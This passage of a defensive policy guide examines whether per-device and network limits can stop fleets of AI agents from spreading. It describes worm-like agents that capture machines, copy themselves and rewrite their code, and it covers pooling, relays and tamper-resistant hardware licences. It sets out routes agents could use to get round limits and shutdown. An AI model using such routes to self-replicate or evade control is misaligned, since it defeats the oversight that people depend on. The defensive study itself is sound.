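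The estimate is crude and could be wrong in either direction. The Toronto worm slowed down partly because it ran out of easy machines, so c might be higher in a larger network. Amodei was also writing about much more capable agents, which would waste fewer attempts. If they captured five times as many machines a week, the shares they needed would be one-fifth as large. But a worm that spread widely would attract a response from governments and software companies, which no laboratory run included. The numbers support the experts' doubts that agents like those in the Toronto study could take over the whole internet. They don't rule out a large botnet built from badly defended networks with many strong machines, or count against Madduluri's case, in which a few well-chosen targets are enough.

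### Why the count will rise

The share f depends on the hardware people own and the size of the smallest capable model. Few homes have a chip with 80 GB of memory, but the 27-billion-weight model that Air and colleagues tested would need only about 13.5 GB for its weights at four bits each, so it could fit on a 24 GB gaming card. Their test used a larger data-centre chip, and compressing the model might make it less reliable. Even so, the hardware needed for this kind of attack is getting closer to what people have at home. This fits with Epoch AI's finding that one gaming card can run models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier.

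On the worm project's website, Guan and colleagues likewise note that worms will have more computing power available as consumer devices become able to run language models. At the laboratory's pace, an increase in f from 1 to 5 per cent would cut the doubling time from ten weeks to just over two. With losses like Mirai's, the same increase would make a shrinking worm grow.

A per-device limit could therefore hinder recruiting in one way. If a law kept the memory of all consumer devices too small for a capable model, f would stay close to zero in people's homes. The law would have to cover everyone's devices, because restricting only the fleet's own would not change the other machines its agents could take over. Regulators would also have to lower the memory limit as smaller models improved.

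Captured devices could get around a memory limit by splitting a model among them, as 42 phones did with DeepSeek-R1. At the speed of those phones over the internet, an agent would need more than a day to take 200 steps against one target, although the devices could work on hundreds of targets at once. Cameras and routers usually have too little memory to make even this practical.

### What to check in a particular fleet

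An assessor should look first for the strongest machine that any device in the fleet can reach. None of the company's 500 handheld scanners, each with 4 GB of memory, can run a capable model. But if an engineer's workstation on the same network has an 80 GB chip, an agent that captures the workstation can use it to answer questions from all 500 scanners. The chips in the Toronto experiment handled between three and six requests at once, so most of the scanners would be waiting. They could take turns, though, and an agent planning a slow attack might need only a few of them at a time. Removing the workstation from the scanners' network would limit the fleet more than halving the speed of every scanner.

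The search should include other people's machines, such as visitors' laptops, suppliers' servers and computers in neighbouring offices on a shared network. Agents can also rent servers rather than hack into them, so the assessor should list every payment card and cloud account the agents could use, with its spending limit.

Next, the assessor needs to know how well the agents capture machines. A specialist can test this on an isolated copy of the network, using the strongest model that the earlier checks found the fleet could borrow or run. The test should last for days and allow many attempts, since the Toronto worm failed more than half the time and still spread. It should record how many machines the agents capture for each strong machine they control, which gives a local value for c. An inventory of the network gives f. If the product of c, f and s is well below the rate at which the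 company would find and clean infected machines, the fleet is unlikely to grow for long on its own.

Even if the result is low, the capture of a single machine could be harmful. That machine might hold the passwords for a payment system or control a water pump, and the agents would then have what they needed without taking over any more. The assessor should list such machines separately, however little computing power they have.

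The specialist also has to keep the test's safety controls outside the machines under attack. Several times, the Toronto worm rewrote its own code after an attempt failed, and the researchers had placed every barrier in the underlying host system, where the worm could not reach it. A per-device limit has the same problem if software on the device enforces it, because an agent with administrator control may be able to switch it off.

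## Check whether the limit on the device holds, and for how long

Governments have limited the power of individual computers before. In the 1990s the United States required a licence to export fast computers to countries such as China, India and Russia, which might have used them to design weapons. Buyers could get round the limit by joining slower computers together, and ordinary computers became faster every year. The export rules on AI chips have run into the same two problems.

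### The export limits of the 1990s

Officials rated each computer in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. From January 1996, civilian buyers in these countries could buy a machine rated up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. In August 2000 the president raised the limit to 28,000. Manufacturers expected an eight-processor computer of about 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001, and the new limit was just high enough to exempt it.

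Four months later the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, called the whole system ineffective. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that people had already built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy. The fastest mass-market processor of August 2000 reached between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, so about twenty would match that total. One cluster was at a research centre in India, a restricted country. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

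The auditors also criticised the MTOPS rating because it depended almost entirely on a processor's clock speed and left out how fast the computer could fetch data from memory. A government committee had looked at three other ways of rating a single computer, but none dealt with clusters.

The one thing in the limit's favour was that clusters were hard to run. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory said that running a cluster was harder than building one, because staff had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software did on a single large machine. This is now less of an obstacle for AI, because programs like *Parallax* assign each part of a model to a device.

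In January 2001 the government raised the limit to 85,000 MTOPS, partly because of clusters. A year later it raised the limit to 190,000, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). That was 27 times the limit six years earlier. A phone rated at 10 trillion FLOP/s is about fifty times as fast as the 190,000 MTOPS limit allowed, though the two ratings count operations differently.

### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

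In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China. The rule covered chips with a processing score of at least 4,800, about the score of Nvidia's A100, but only if their links to other chips were also fast. ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) puts the threshold for the links at 600 GB a second. The link condition was an attempt to limit pooling, since a chip with slow links is less useful in a large cluster.

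Nvidia responded with the A800, which was as fast as the A100 but had links of 400 GB a second, and later with the H800, a similarly modified version of the H100. CSET reports that the US government came to believe such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". DeepSeek later trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800s.

The October 2023 rule dropped the condition on links. A data-centre chip now needed a full licence if it scored 4,800 or more, however slow its links were. It also needed one if it scored at least 1,600 and had a "performance density" of at least 5.92, where

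performance density = processing score ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The Bureau of Industry and Security said it designed the density threshold to prevent workarounds. Suppose a chip of 800 square millimetres scores 4,800 and so has a density of 6. If the manufacturer divides the design into three smaller chips, each scores 1,600 and still has a density of 6, so each still needs a licence. With four chips, each scores 1,200 and falls outside the rule.

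The rule adds up the scores of all the chips on one circuit board, so a company can't avoid it by mounting several small chips side by side. But it doesn't add up scores across separate boards. A buyer can use cables to connect ten boards that each score just under 1,600, which together have about the same rated speed as one H100.

CSET points out other gaps. Chinese companies could still borrow computing power by renting restricted chips from cloud providers based in most other countries. They could also send an Nvidia RTX 4090, a powerful gaming card, to a subsidiary in Vietnam without a licence. The government expected to update the rules every year.

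Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its 384 chips together reach about 300 PFLOP/s (300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second), while the 72 chips in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 reach about 180 PFLOP/s. Each Huawei chip is a little under a third as fast as an Nvidia one, but the whole system is about 67 per cent faster. A limit of one PFLOP/s per chip would therefore ban the slower system and allow the faster one.

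Huawei needs many more chips, a great deal of cabling and much more electricity to do this. It also puts all the chips in one place, with very fast links between them. A fleet of phones has no such links, so CloudMatrix is better evidence about limits on chips in data centres than about limits on phones.

### Limits that a manufacturer builds in

A limit on a fleet has to hold for years on machines that their owners, or agents with administrator control, can change. Under an export rule, by contrast, a chip is checked only once, at the border. The simplest way to limit a device is to sell it with a permanently slower chip, as Nvidia did with the A800, which has slower links to other chips.

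Someone has to confirm that the chip is as slow as its maker says. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule on chips for China requires an independent American laboratory to test them before they leave the country. The laboratory must have no financial interest in the sale, and it can test a sample from each batch. The exporter also has to explain any changes to the chip's specifications since launch. These tests are practical, but they measure the chip's speed only on the day of the test.

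Nvidia has also tried to limit one kind of work. In 2021 it began selling gaming cards that ran at about half speed when they detected that the owner was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that more cards would go to gamers. By the middle of 2022, miners were using them at full speed. The limit lasted little more than a year, even though Nvidia controlled both the card and its official software and the limit didn't affect ordinary buyers. A limit on AI would affect many more people, and some of them would have just as strong a reason to remove it.

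### Slowing a chip while it runs

A group at Princeton University has designed circuits that could slow a chip's AI work at any moment and return it to full speed later. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) argue that such a control must be in hardware because a capable agent may be able to change any software on the machine, including its own safeguards.

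The circuits act on the small, fast memories inside the chip. The most important is a cache, which keeps recently used data close to the processor so the processor doesn't have to wait for main memory. The group simulated an A100 and measured how much AI performance fell when they cut each resource to one-eighth or made a delay eight times as long.

| What the circuit restricts | Loss when reading a prompt | Loss when writing an answer |
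|---|---|---|
| Size of the cache | 80% | 3% |
| Delay in reaching the cache | 3% | 80% |
| Rate at which the cache sends data | 66% | 19% |
| Access to the fast memory beside each core | 63% | 17% |

An 80 per cent loss of speed means that the same work takes five times as long. A model's reading and writing need different controls. When the model reads a prompt, it uses the same data many times, so with a smaller cache the chip has to keep fetching that data from main memory. When it writes, there is too little arithmetic to keep the chip busy while it waits for memory, so a longer memory delay slows writing more than reading.

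The extra circuitry is tiny. Each control needs at most about 10,000 flip-flops (circuits that store a single bit), and one needs none. The slowdown takes full effect within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a ten-thousandth of a second on an A100. Most of the six other programs tested, including scientific and graphics work, slowed far less than the AI did, whereas switching off some of the chip's cores would have slowed nearly everything.

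Ma and Forzani's results come from simulation, and nobody has yet built the circuits into a chip. The design also assumes that nobody can alter the hardware and that something reliable will decide when to use it, such as an outside authority that sends a coded signal or a detector on the chip that recognises dangerous behaviour. The detector would depend on research that is far from finished.

The main advantage of throttling a fleet is that an authority could slow every chip at once. If all the chips lost 80 per cent of their speed, so would the fleet, whatever its size. For example, the Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of its test network. On throttled chips it would have taken 25 days, if the model's speed had been the only constraint. But throttling would not have made the model's answers worse, and an operator who expected it could prepare by using five times as many chips,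 as long as the work divided well among them.

### Licences that expire

A chip could also need regular permission to keep running. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a 2024 memo on the website of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes adding a secure processor to every high-performance AI chip. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) lists the parts, which could work together like this:

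1. An authority issues a licence with an expiry date and a maximum size of computation. It signs the licence with a code that others can't forge.
2. The secure processor checks the signature and compares the date with a protected clock.
3. Every program has to pass through the secure processor on its way to the AI chip. The secure processor works out how many FLOP the program needs and blocks it if that is too many.
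4. When the licence expires, the chip refuses large jobs until the authority renews it.

If small models improved, the authority could lower the limit at the next licence renewal, including on chips it had approved years earlier, which isn't possible with a fixed limit. A stolen chip would stop doing large jobs once its licence ran out.

An operator could divide a large job into pieces small enough for each chip's licence. To prevent this, the memo also suggests having the secure processors exchange messages that nobody could fake, so that they could detect when their chips were sharing one job and apply the limit to the total. Developers could also encrypt a model's weights so that only chips with secure processors could run it.

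The hard part is protecting the hardware from its owner. The memo proposes sensors that detect any attempt to open the case, a power supply that keeps them working when the machine is unplugged, and a device that permanently disables the chip if someone tampers with it. One option for disabling the chip is nanothermite, which burns at very high temperatures. That might be acceptable in a locked server room, but seems unlikely to be in a phone.

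In August 2024 the team hoped to demonstrate convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. It rated the readiness of the parts between 2 and 6 on a scale that runs to 9. In 2026, Ma and Forzani cited a survey of such schemes, which found that those meant to enforce rules were still mostly policy proposals.

| Method | State in 2026 | Main weakness for a fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently slower chips | on sale | an operator can connect more of them |
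| Laboratory tests before export | in use for some chips | they don't detect later changes |
| Limits on one kind of work | sold from 2021, lifted by 2022 | owners have a reason to remove them |
| Slowing the chip while it runs | simulated | it needs new chips and a reliable trigger |
| Expiring licences | designed | they need new chips that owners can't tamper with |

### Old chips

Even if every manufacturer adopted one of the new designs tomorrow, the machines people already own would not change. Guan and colleagues estimate that 15 to 20 million data-centre chips shipped in four years, which suggests roughly how many AI chips would remain outside the system, not counting gaming cards or phones.

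Old chips can be very useful to someone avoiding a limit. In Rahman's simulation of training with nodes no larger than 16 H100s, the best choice was often the A100, which dates from 2020. It is cheap and plentiful, and it has a lot of memory for its speed.

Suppose a company has 1,000 workstations and replaces a quarter of them each year with new ones limited to a fifth of the old speed. After three years, 750 workstations are limited and 250 are not. The limited ones have as much computing power as 150 old ones, so the 250 old ones still supply more than 60 per cent of the fleet's total. An assessor who looked only at the model currently on sale would miss most of the fleet's computing power.

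### Small models keep improving

A limit can also weaken while every device obeys it, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same hardware. Epoch AI's data on models that fit on a gaming card include several with about 8 billion weights, or 4 GB. In April 2024, Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 30 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and 41 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a broader academic exam. In May 2025, a DeepSeek model of almost the same size scored 61 and 74 per cent on these tests. A phone limited to 4 GB of weights could have run either model.

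The newer model reasons at length before it answers, so it is slower to use. At 19 tokens a second, a phone takes about nine minutes to generate 10,000 tokens of reasoning. A speed limit therefore still has some effect on these models, but mainly on how long the user waits.

The same data show how quickly the model needed for a given score can shrink. In January 2025 a model with 33 billion weights scored 62 per cent on GPQA Diamond and 74 on MMLU-Pro. The 8-billion-weight model had matched it by May. In August a model with 4 billion weights scored 61 per cent on GPQA Diamond but only 52 on MMLU-Pro. The GPQA Diamond scores alone would therefore have suggested that models had shrunk about eightfold in seven months with almost no loss in performance.

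A larger study, *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), found a similar pace. For each of more than 5,000 open models, it averaged the scores on six tests. The model size needed to average 35 per cent fell about tenfold in a year. Puri warns, as Epoch AI does, that tuning models to the tests may inflate such scores.

One way to estimate the exaggeration is to compare public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, did this with 17 tests. Open models of all sizes were 4 to 6 months behind the best closed models on the public tests, but 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. If small models are also four months further behind on private tests, Epoch AI's lag of 6 to 12 months for models that run on a gaming card becomes 10 to 16 months.

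Larger open models catch up with closed models sooner than smaller open models do. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best larger open models have been about four months behind the best closed models on its combined index of capabilities. Most are too big for one gaming card, but a fleet could run them by pooling devices or renting a server. A limit on single devices therefore gives less warning of what a connected fleet can do than of what one device can do alone.

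Epoch AI measures the lag for the best gaming card on sale, and those cards get faster and gain memory over time. A fixed legal limit would stop that source of progress and leave only improvements in models, so the lag would probably grow.

### How long a limit lasts

An assessor can estimate when a model that is now too large will have an equally good successor small enough for the device:

years until it fits = log(S / L) / log(r)

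Here S is the memory that the smallest adequate model needs today, L is the memory that the limit leaves for weights, and r is the factor by which an equally good model shrinks each year. The table is for a phone with 5 GB available for weights. Puri's result suggests that r could be as high as 10, but given the problems with public tests, lower values are worth trying too.

| Smallest model that can do the job today | Memory at four bits | r = 2 | r = 4 | r = 10 |
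|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion weights | 13.5 GB | 17 months | 9 months | 5 months |
| 70 billion weights | 35 GB | 2.8 years | 17 months | 10 months |
| 671 billion weights (DeepSeek-R1) | 336 GB | 6 years | 3 years | 22 months |

The first row is the size of the open model that broke into a machine and copied itself in a third of Air and colleagues' attempts. If small models keep improving at roughly these rates, a phone could run an equally capable model within about a year and a half. The estimates for the largest model are much less certain, because nobody knows whether everything it can do will fit into a model 67 times smaller. Abilities that depend on remembering many facts may be harder to compress.

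To keep the same abilities out of reach permanently, a regulator would have to lower the limit as fast as models shrank. The limit would have to halve every year if r is 2, every six months if r is 4, and every three and a half months if r is 10. After three years, a limit of 8 GB would have fallen to 1 GB if r is 2, or to 8 MB if r is 10, and few modern apps would run in 8 MB.

Past limits have mostly risen. The government changed the limits on exported computers seven times between 1993 and January 2002, and from 1996 on, each change raised the limit for China, India and Russia. The 2023 chip rule tightened the one before it, but the 2026 rule allows case-by-case licences for chips with scores up to 21,000, more than four times the 2022 threshold. Manufacturers and customers press for higher limits as technology improves, and a limit meant to contain AI would need to fall despite that pressure.

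Lowering the limit for new devices also does not affect old ones. If people keep their devices for four years and the limit can't be changed after sale, the regulator has to choose a limit that will still be low enough four years later. The limit must then start 16 times lower than today's models would require when r is 2, and 256 times lower when r is 4. Expiring licences would remove the need for this margin, which is the best argument for developing them.

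### Harms that a small model can already do

Even today's limits are too late to prevent some harms. Puri simulated campaigns of disinformation, targeted scam emails, voice cloning and fake images, using models with fewer than 30 billion weights. For each simulation, Puri broke a real case into text, sound and images, measured what it took to produce each piece on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, and then varied the assumptions. Consumer hardware could have handled nearly all the campaigns. Ten V100s, which Puri says cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would have been enough even for the highest estimates.

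One network of automated accounts published roughly 50,000 to 100,000 posts about Brexit. If each post took 50 tokens, one phone generating 19 tokens a second could produce 100,000 posts in about three days. A limit ten times stricter would stretch that to a month, but ten phones under the stricter limit could still do it in three days.

Puri measured how much computing the campaigns would need, not whether they would succeed. Small models may not be good enough for all of them, and a campaign also needs accounts, victims and ways to avoid detection. Puri does cite some evidence of small models' ability, an experiment in which open models with as few as 7 billion weights were more politically persuasive than a human control group.

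Puri also measured five ordinary uses of AI: recognising objects for self-driving cars, predicting the structure of proteins, transcribing calls, detecting spam and training recommendation systems. All five needed more computing than any of the harmful campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would have stopped the ordinary work first. This argument is strongest for limits on chips in general. Companies do much of this work in data centres, so a limit that applied only to phones could leave it unaffected, though not the work done in self-driving cars, which need their computers on board.

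Limits on computing power still help against harms that grow with scale. Puri gives mass surveillance and swarms of automated drones as examples. But a per-device limit restricts the scale of these harms only if something also restricts the number of devices.

### What to check on the fleet's own devices

The assessor should first find out what enforces the limit. If it is a setting in the operating system, a specialist can give an agent administrator control of a spare device and see whether the device ever exceeds the limit. If the limit comes from the chip, the specialist should measure the speed of a sample of devices, including the oldest still in use, rather than rely on the catalogue.

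The assessor should then give the result an expiry date. The table above is a starting point for choosing one, but a direct test is better. Whenever a much stronger small model comes out, the assessor can load it onto one of the fleet's devices and repeat the tests the fleet passed before.

The assessor can also get advance warning by having one of today's frontier models attempt the fleet's most worrying task in an isolated test. If it fails, a model on a single device is unlikely to succeed soon. If it succeeds, and the fleet consists of workstations with good gaming cards, Epoch AI's lag suggests that an open model that can do the task may fit on each workstation within 6 to 16 months. For phones it will probably take longer, and the formula gives a rough idea of how much longer.

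## Choose limits on the network and on the fleet as a whole

The checks may reveal gaps that no limit on a chip will close, such as an open route to a commercial model or an unguarded workstation on the same network. Closing them requires limiting the links between machines or the total computing that the fleet may do. Limiting links can also block security updates and orders to stop, which arrive over the same network as outside help.

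### Limits on borrowing

The surest way to prevent borrowing is to give the device no network link. A factory camera that sorts parts may never need one. But a technician then has to visit every device to install an update or read its records. At 15 minutes a visit, one update for 10,000 devices would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. A specialist also has to test the isolation, because it can fail, as it did with the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

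Most operators will prefer a short list of permitted destinations. A firewall drops any outgoing connection to a destination that isn't on the list. If the list contains only the update server and the fleet's own control server, a call to a commercial model or a rented server fails, even when the agent has a stolen key. The list takes staff time to maintain, and features break when a supplier changes its addresses.

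A list of permitted destinations fails if one of them can pass messages on. For example, if the devices may use a shared document store, an agent can leave a question in a document, and a program elsewhere can read it, ask a frontier model and write the answer underneath. A phone with its own mobile connection also bypasses the office firewall, so the operator has to enforce the list on the phone or through the mobile network.

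Tomašev and colleagues, who proposed the patchwork hypothesis, suggest a stricter arrangement. Agents would reach outside data only through vetted gateways, and a person would approve their code, payments and messages before these took effect outside. They describe a "leakage problem": a network of agents is valuable because it can affect the world, but every channel it uses to do so is also a possible way out. They also doubt that people could keep up with the approvals. A coding agent working continuously takes about 840 steps an hour. If one step in a hundred needed a minute of someone's attention, 1,000 agents would need about 140 reviewers at all times.

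The operator can also leave the route open and rely on the provider to meter it. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways of controlling AI hardware by how close they are to practical use. Metering by the provider is ready now, because cloud companies already suspend accounts and record each customer's chips, hours and network traffic for billing. One scheme would warn the provider when a customer's total chip-hours passed a set fraction of a legal threshold, without anyone looking at the customer's data or code.

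Metering doesn't cover machines that the customer owns, and a customer can split a job between several providers or move it to a country with looser rules. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that companies selling computing power should have legal obligations concerning how customers develop and use AI. Those companies would have to share their records to detect split jobs.

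### Limits on which chips may connect

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, proposed a "fixed set", a limit on pooling that is built into the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the manufacturer assembles chips into pods and each chip accepts fast connections only from others in its pod. Links to anything outside would be slow. If someone added a chip or changed the software that runs the chips, the chips would detect this and shut down.

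A more flexible version gives every chip an identity that nobody can forge and a cap on how many other chips it may exchange data with. A regulator could raise or lower the cap later. In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre (2025) proposes a similar limit, a list of the chips that each chip may exchange data with, and suggests that several authorities could share control of the permissions.

O'Gara and colleagues point out three weaknesses. Chips in large clusters break regularly, so a pod needs a secure way to admit replacements, and they leave open how to provide one. An operator who tampered with a few devices could use them to carry training updates between pods. And low-communication training may not need fast links between pods.

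The effect depends on how slow the outside links are. Ansari describes a proposal to hold them below 1 GB a second, which is 80 times the 100 megabits a second in Rahman's simulated training runs. Rahman writes that a fixed set would directly block the communication DiLoCo needs. But a limit of 1 GB a second would leave DiLoCo far more bandwidth than it needs. In the simulation, training became extremely expensive only at around 10 megabits a second. Ansari rates these restrictions as speculative and found no published analysis of which bandwidth would stop frontier training without harming other users.

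The proposals concern data-centre chips joined by special cables, but phones that share a model send their 25 KB messages over the same Wi-Fi as their other traffic. The operator can use a simpler method for phones, because many Wi-Fi routers have a setting that stops devices on the network from contacting one another. The phones could still pass messages through a server, as Berenbaum and Venkatachalam's four PCs did, so the operator also has to ensure that no permitted server relays them.

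### Rules that count the whole cluster

A law can treat all chips that work together as one machine, so that nobody can avoid it by using many small machines, but the definition determines which fleets it covers. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports on clusters above 10^20 operations a second, but only if they had fast internal networks. Ansari gives the networking threshold as 100 gigabits a second, while Rahman gives 300 for both the order and the rule proposed to carry it out. Even the lower figure is over 1,600 times a typical home upload speed, so the order would not have covered a fleet of phones on home connections, whatever its size.

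The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* avoids this problem by also counting chips that work together over any network. It would ban groups above 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The company with 1,000 workstations, each with a gaming card rated at 80 trillion FLOP/s, has about 81 H100-equivalents. If the rule covered gaming cards, the company would exceed the limit once 199 of them shared a job. A similar rule for phones rated at 10 trillion FLOP/s would apply to groups of about 1,600 or more. Rules like these would also apply to Folding@home, so legislators would have to write exemptions for harmless projects.

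Aguirre would instead limit the computation behind each model output. No output could depend on more than 10^27 FLOP, including training, or on a system running faster than 10^20 FLOP/s. Dividing the work among more machines doesn't reduce either number. But the speed cap equals the combined full speed of about 100,000 H100s, more than 160 times what the earlier example fleet of a million devices delivers. Aguirre chose the caps to prevent superintelligence, and a regulator worried about ordinary fleets would have to set them far lower.

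A counting rule makes a hidden cluster illegal but doesn't reveal where it is. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) warns of "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a training run among several cloud providers so that each sees only a small job. Low-communication training makes this much easier.

### Rahman's ranking

Rahman assessed six ways to prevent or detect secret training runs spread over many sites.

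| Measure | Effect on private groups | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | high | medium | low | yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | high | low | very low | yes |
| Memory threshold for registering clusters | medium | medium | low | yes |
| Short-notice inspections | medium | medium | low | yes |
| Bandwidth caps | high | low | extreme | no |
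| Monitoring internet traffic | very low | very low | medium | no |

Traffic monitoring works poorly because most internet traffic is encrypted, so an observer sees only how much data moves and where it goes. Each site in the simulation needs less than 40 megabits per second, which is below the average American household's upload speed of 57. The operator can also add random pauses or send the data through intermediaries. Kryś and colleagues note that INTELLECT-1's nodes exchanged data only once every 38 minutes and could have waited longer to hide the pattern.

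Bandwidth caps would make training much more expensive, but Rahman sees no practical way to apply them. A site with hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips can easily pay for a faster connection, and there are too many broadband customers to audit. The alternative is to slow everyone's internet far below today's speeds, which voters would not accept.

A chip registry works well because training over many sites wastes computing power, so the operator needs more chips than a data centre would and has more of them to hide. The registry could also check where the chips are. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost under $1 million over several years. If many chips stopped replying at once, that would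 alert the authorities.

The registry would miss smuggled chips and many of those already sold. A research team has warned that this kind of tracking could create a black market in untraceable "ghost chips", according to the University of Cambridge.

Whistleblower programmes need no new hardware. People have to buy, install and repair the equipment at hundreds of sites, and any of them could report the operation. Rahman's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of any resulting penalty. The Senate has passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports.

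Inspections have a precedent in nuclear arms control, where the United States and Russia inspected each other's sites 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. Evidence at one site can lead inspectors to the others. But newer training methods keep working when nodes go offline, so Rahman advises inspecting many suspected sites at once. The memory threshold helps these other measures because it forces the operator to use more sites and therefore more staff.

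Much of this reasoning is weaker for a fleet of cheap devices. The sites in the simulation hold up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, and no government will inspect a million phones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a plan for checking treaties that covers only the use of thousands of AI chips for months. It also says that whistleblower programmes depend on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. Someone who controls a million phones through a software update may need only a handful of accomplices, and the owners of hijacked machines usually know nothing to report. Registering each large fleet, with its operator, its number of devices and the server that updates them, would be more practical.

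### Bandwidth limits in data centres and in homes

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* is more favourable to bandwidth limits, concluding that governments could impose them securely with a year's preparation. Inspectors could replace the cables between server racks, which carry about 400 GB a second, with ones that carry 100 MB a second. They could also attach simple devices to enforce the cap of 100 KB a second on each rack.

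The essay is about known data centres, where inspectors can count the racks and follow the cables, whereas Rahman writes about unknown sites scattered among millions of homes and offices. A company's own fleet is more like a known data centre, since the company knows how many devices it has and controls the routers. A bandwidth cap can therefore work for the fleet even though it would fail as a national policy.

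According to the essay, a cap would not be enough by itself. In reinforcement learning, a developer could use the capped racks to produce attempts at problems and use 5 per cent of its chips, in a hidden data centre, to do the training. The racks would need regular copies of the improved model. At 100 KB a second, a 3 GB part of it would arrive in about eight hours, which is slow but usable.

To prevent this, inspectors could wipe the racks' memory every few minutes and reload the approved model through a separate fast channel. This may not be practical, according to the essay, because they would have to erase more than 99.99 per cent of the memory each time.

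The separate channel is useful for ordinary fleets too. A 1 GB security update takes nearly three hours at 100 KB a second. The operator can lift the cap for the update server alone, as long as each device accepts only updates digitally signed by the manufacturer.

### Limits on recruiting

The Mirai botnet got into cameras and routers by trying a short list of factory-set names and passwords. A manufacturer can prevent this very cheaply by giving every device its own password. Owners can fix other flaws by installing security patches, although the makers of cheap devices often stop issuing them after a few years. An agent that studies each machine can look for flaws nobody has patched, so patches reduce the number of easy targets but don't eliminate them.

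Dividing a network into segments separated by firewalls limits what an agent can reach after it gets in. Suppose a worm enters a company with 1,000 machines and captures 61.8 per cent of the machines it can reach, the same share as in the Toronto experiment. On an undivided network, it captures about 620 machines. If the company has 20 segments of 50 machines and the firewalls confine the worm to one, it captures about 31. These numbers are only illustrative, because the experiment did not include a segmented network.

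A firewall can also separate the worm from its model. In a network segment with no machine strong enough to run the model and no route to one, the Toronto worm's copies could not plan anything new.

Dividing the network into segments inconveniences staff, who need printers, databases and shared files in other segments. Every exception the operator makes for them is a route that an agent could use. The worst weakness is usually the computer that administrators use to manage all the segments. An agent that captures it can reach every segment, so that computer needs stricter protection than any device in the fleet.

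### Limits on how agents deal with one another

Many weak agents may be able to do together what none could do alone, so the operator can limit how they interact. Tomašev and colleagues propose a set of rules for a market in which agents buy and sell services. Every agent would have an identity tied to a verified legal owner and a registered role that determines what it may do. For example, an agent that runs code could call one that holds data only through a slow, monitored gateway.

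The market would also have circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges. Software would monitor the market for warning signs, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents or one group taking an unusually large share of the computing power. It would first slow the agents involved or charge them more. If that failed, it could pause all non-essential activity until someone had worked out the cause. The market could also quarantine an agent that was creating many new agents, or limit its computing power.

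A small fee for each interaction would make mass attempts expensive. The 10,000 phones in the earlier example make about 1.6 million attempts at a problem each day. At a tenth of a cent per attempt, their operator would owe about $1,600 a day. The fee works only if the agents have to test their answers on someone else's system, because an operator whose fleet can run the test on its own devices would owe nothing.

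Stopping one agent may not stop its work, because it may already have passed parts of the job to other agents. The paper therefore calls for records of every delegated task, so that an overseer can stop them all. It also predicts that careful agents will lose business if safety checks make them slower and more expensive, and suggests safety certificates that would let them charge more. These rules are proposals for a future market, and nobody has tested them together. They also bind only agents that stay inside the market, so the operator still has to block other ways for agents to communicate.

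### What a tighter link takes away

A device that can't call a frontier model may also be unable to download a patch, send its records to a supervisor or receive an order to stop. The operator can partly avoid this with a receive-only link, which still delivers patches and stop orders but prevents the agent from sending questions to an outside model. The device can't send its records over that link either, so the supervisor has to collect them in person.

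Blocking outside models can also make a fleet harder to stop. Kryś and colleagues point out that running a strong model at scale usually requires specialised chips in a few data centres, where a government can intervene. If the model is shared across many people's computers with no central coordinator, a government may have no such place to intervene. When the paper appeared in July 2025, no training system was fully decentralised, but several companies were working towards one.

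If 10,000 phones all rely on a model run by one provider, the provider can cut them off by closing one account. If the operator splits DeepSeek-R1 across the phones in 238 chains of 42, shutting down the fleet requires stopping at least one phone in every chain, and more if there are spares. The chains are much slower, so the fleet is less capable, but it is much harder to shut down. Where the work requires a strong model, allowing metered access that the provider can close may be safer than a ban that leads the operator to pool devices.

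The expiring licences described earlier could stop a device that nobody can reach, because they work without a stop order. In O'Gara and colleagues' version, each licence covers a fixed amount of work instead of a period of time, and the chip shuts down or slows once that work is done. The licence carries a serial number and the identity of one chip, so the owner cannot use it twice or copy it to other chips.

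These licences could also limit the fleet's total computation. Suppose a regulator wants to keep a million phones below 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. The licence issuer can allow the whole fleet 10^22 FLOP a day, which is 10^16 for each phone, or just under an hour of computing at 3 trillion FLOP/s. If the fleet grows to two million phones, the issuer halves each phone's allowance to keep the total the same. This requires hardware that phones don't yet have, and the limit wouldn't cover unlicensed devices.

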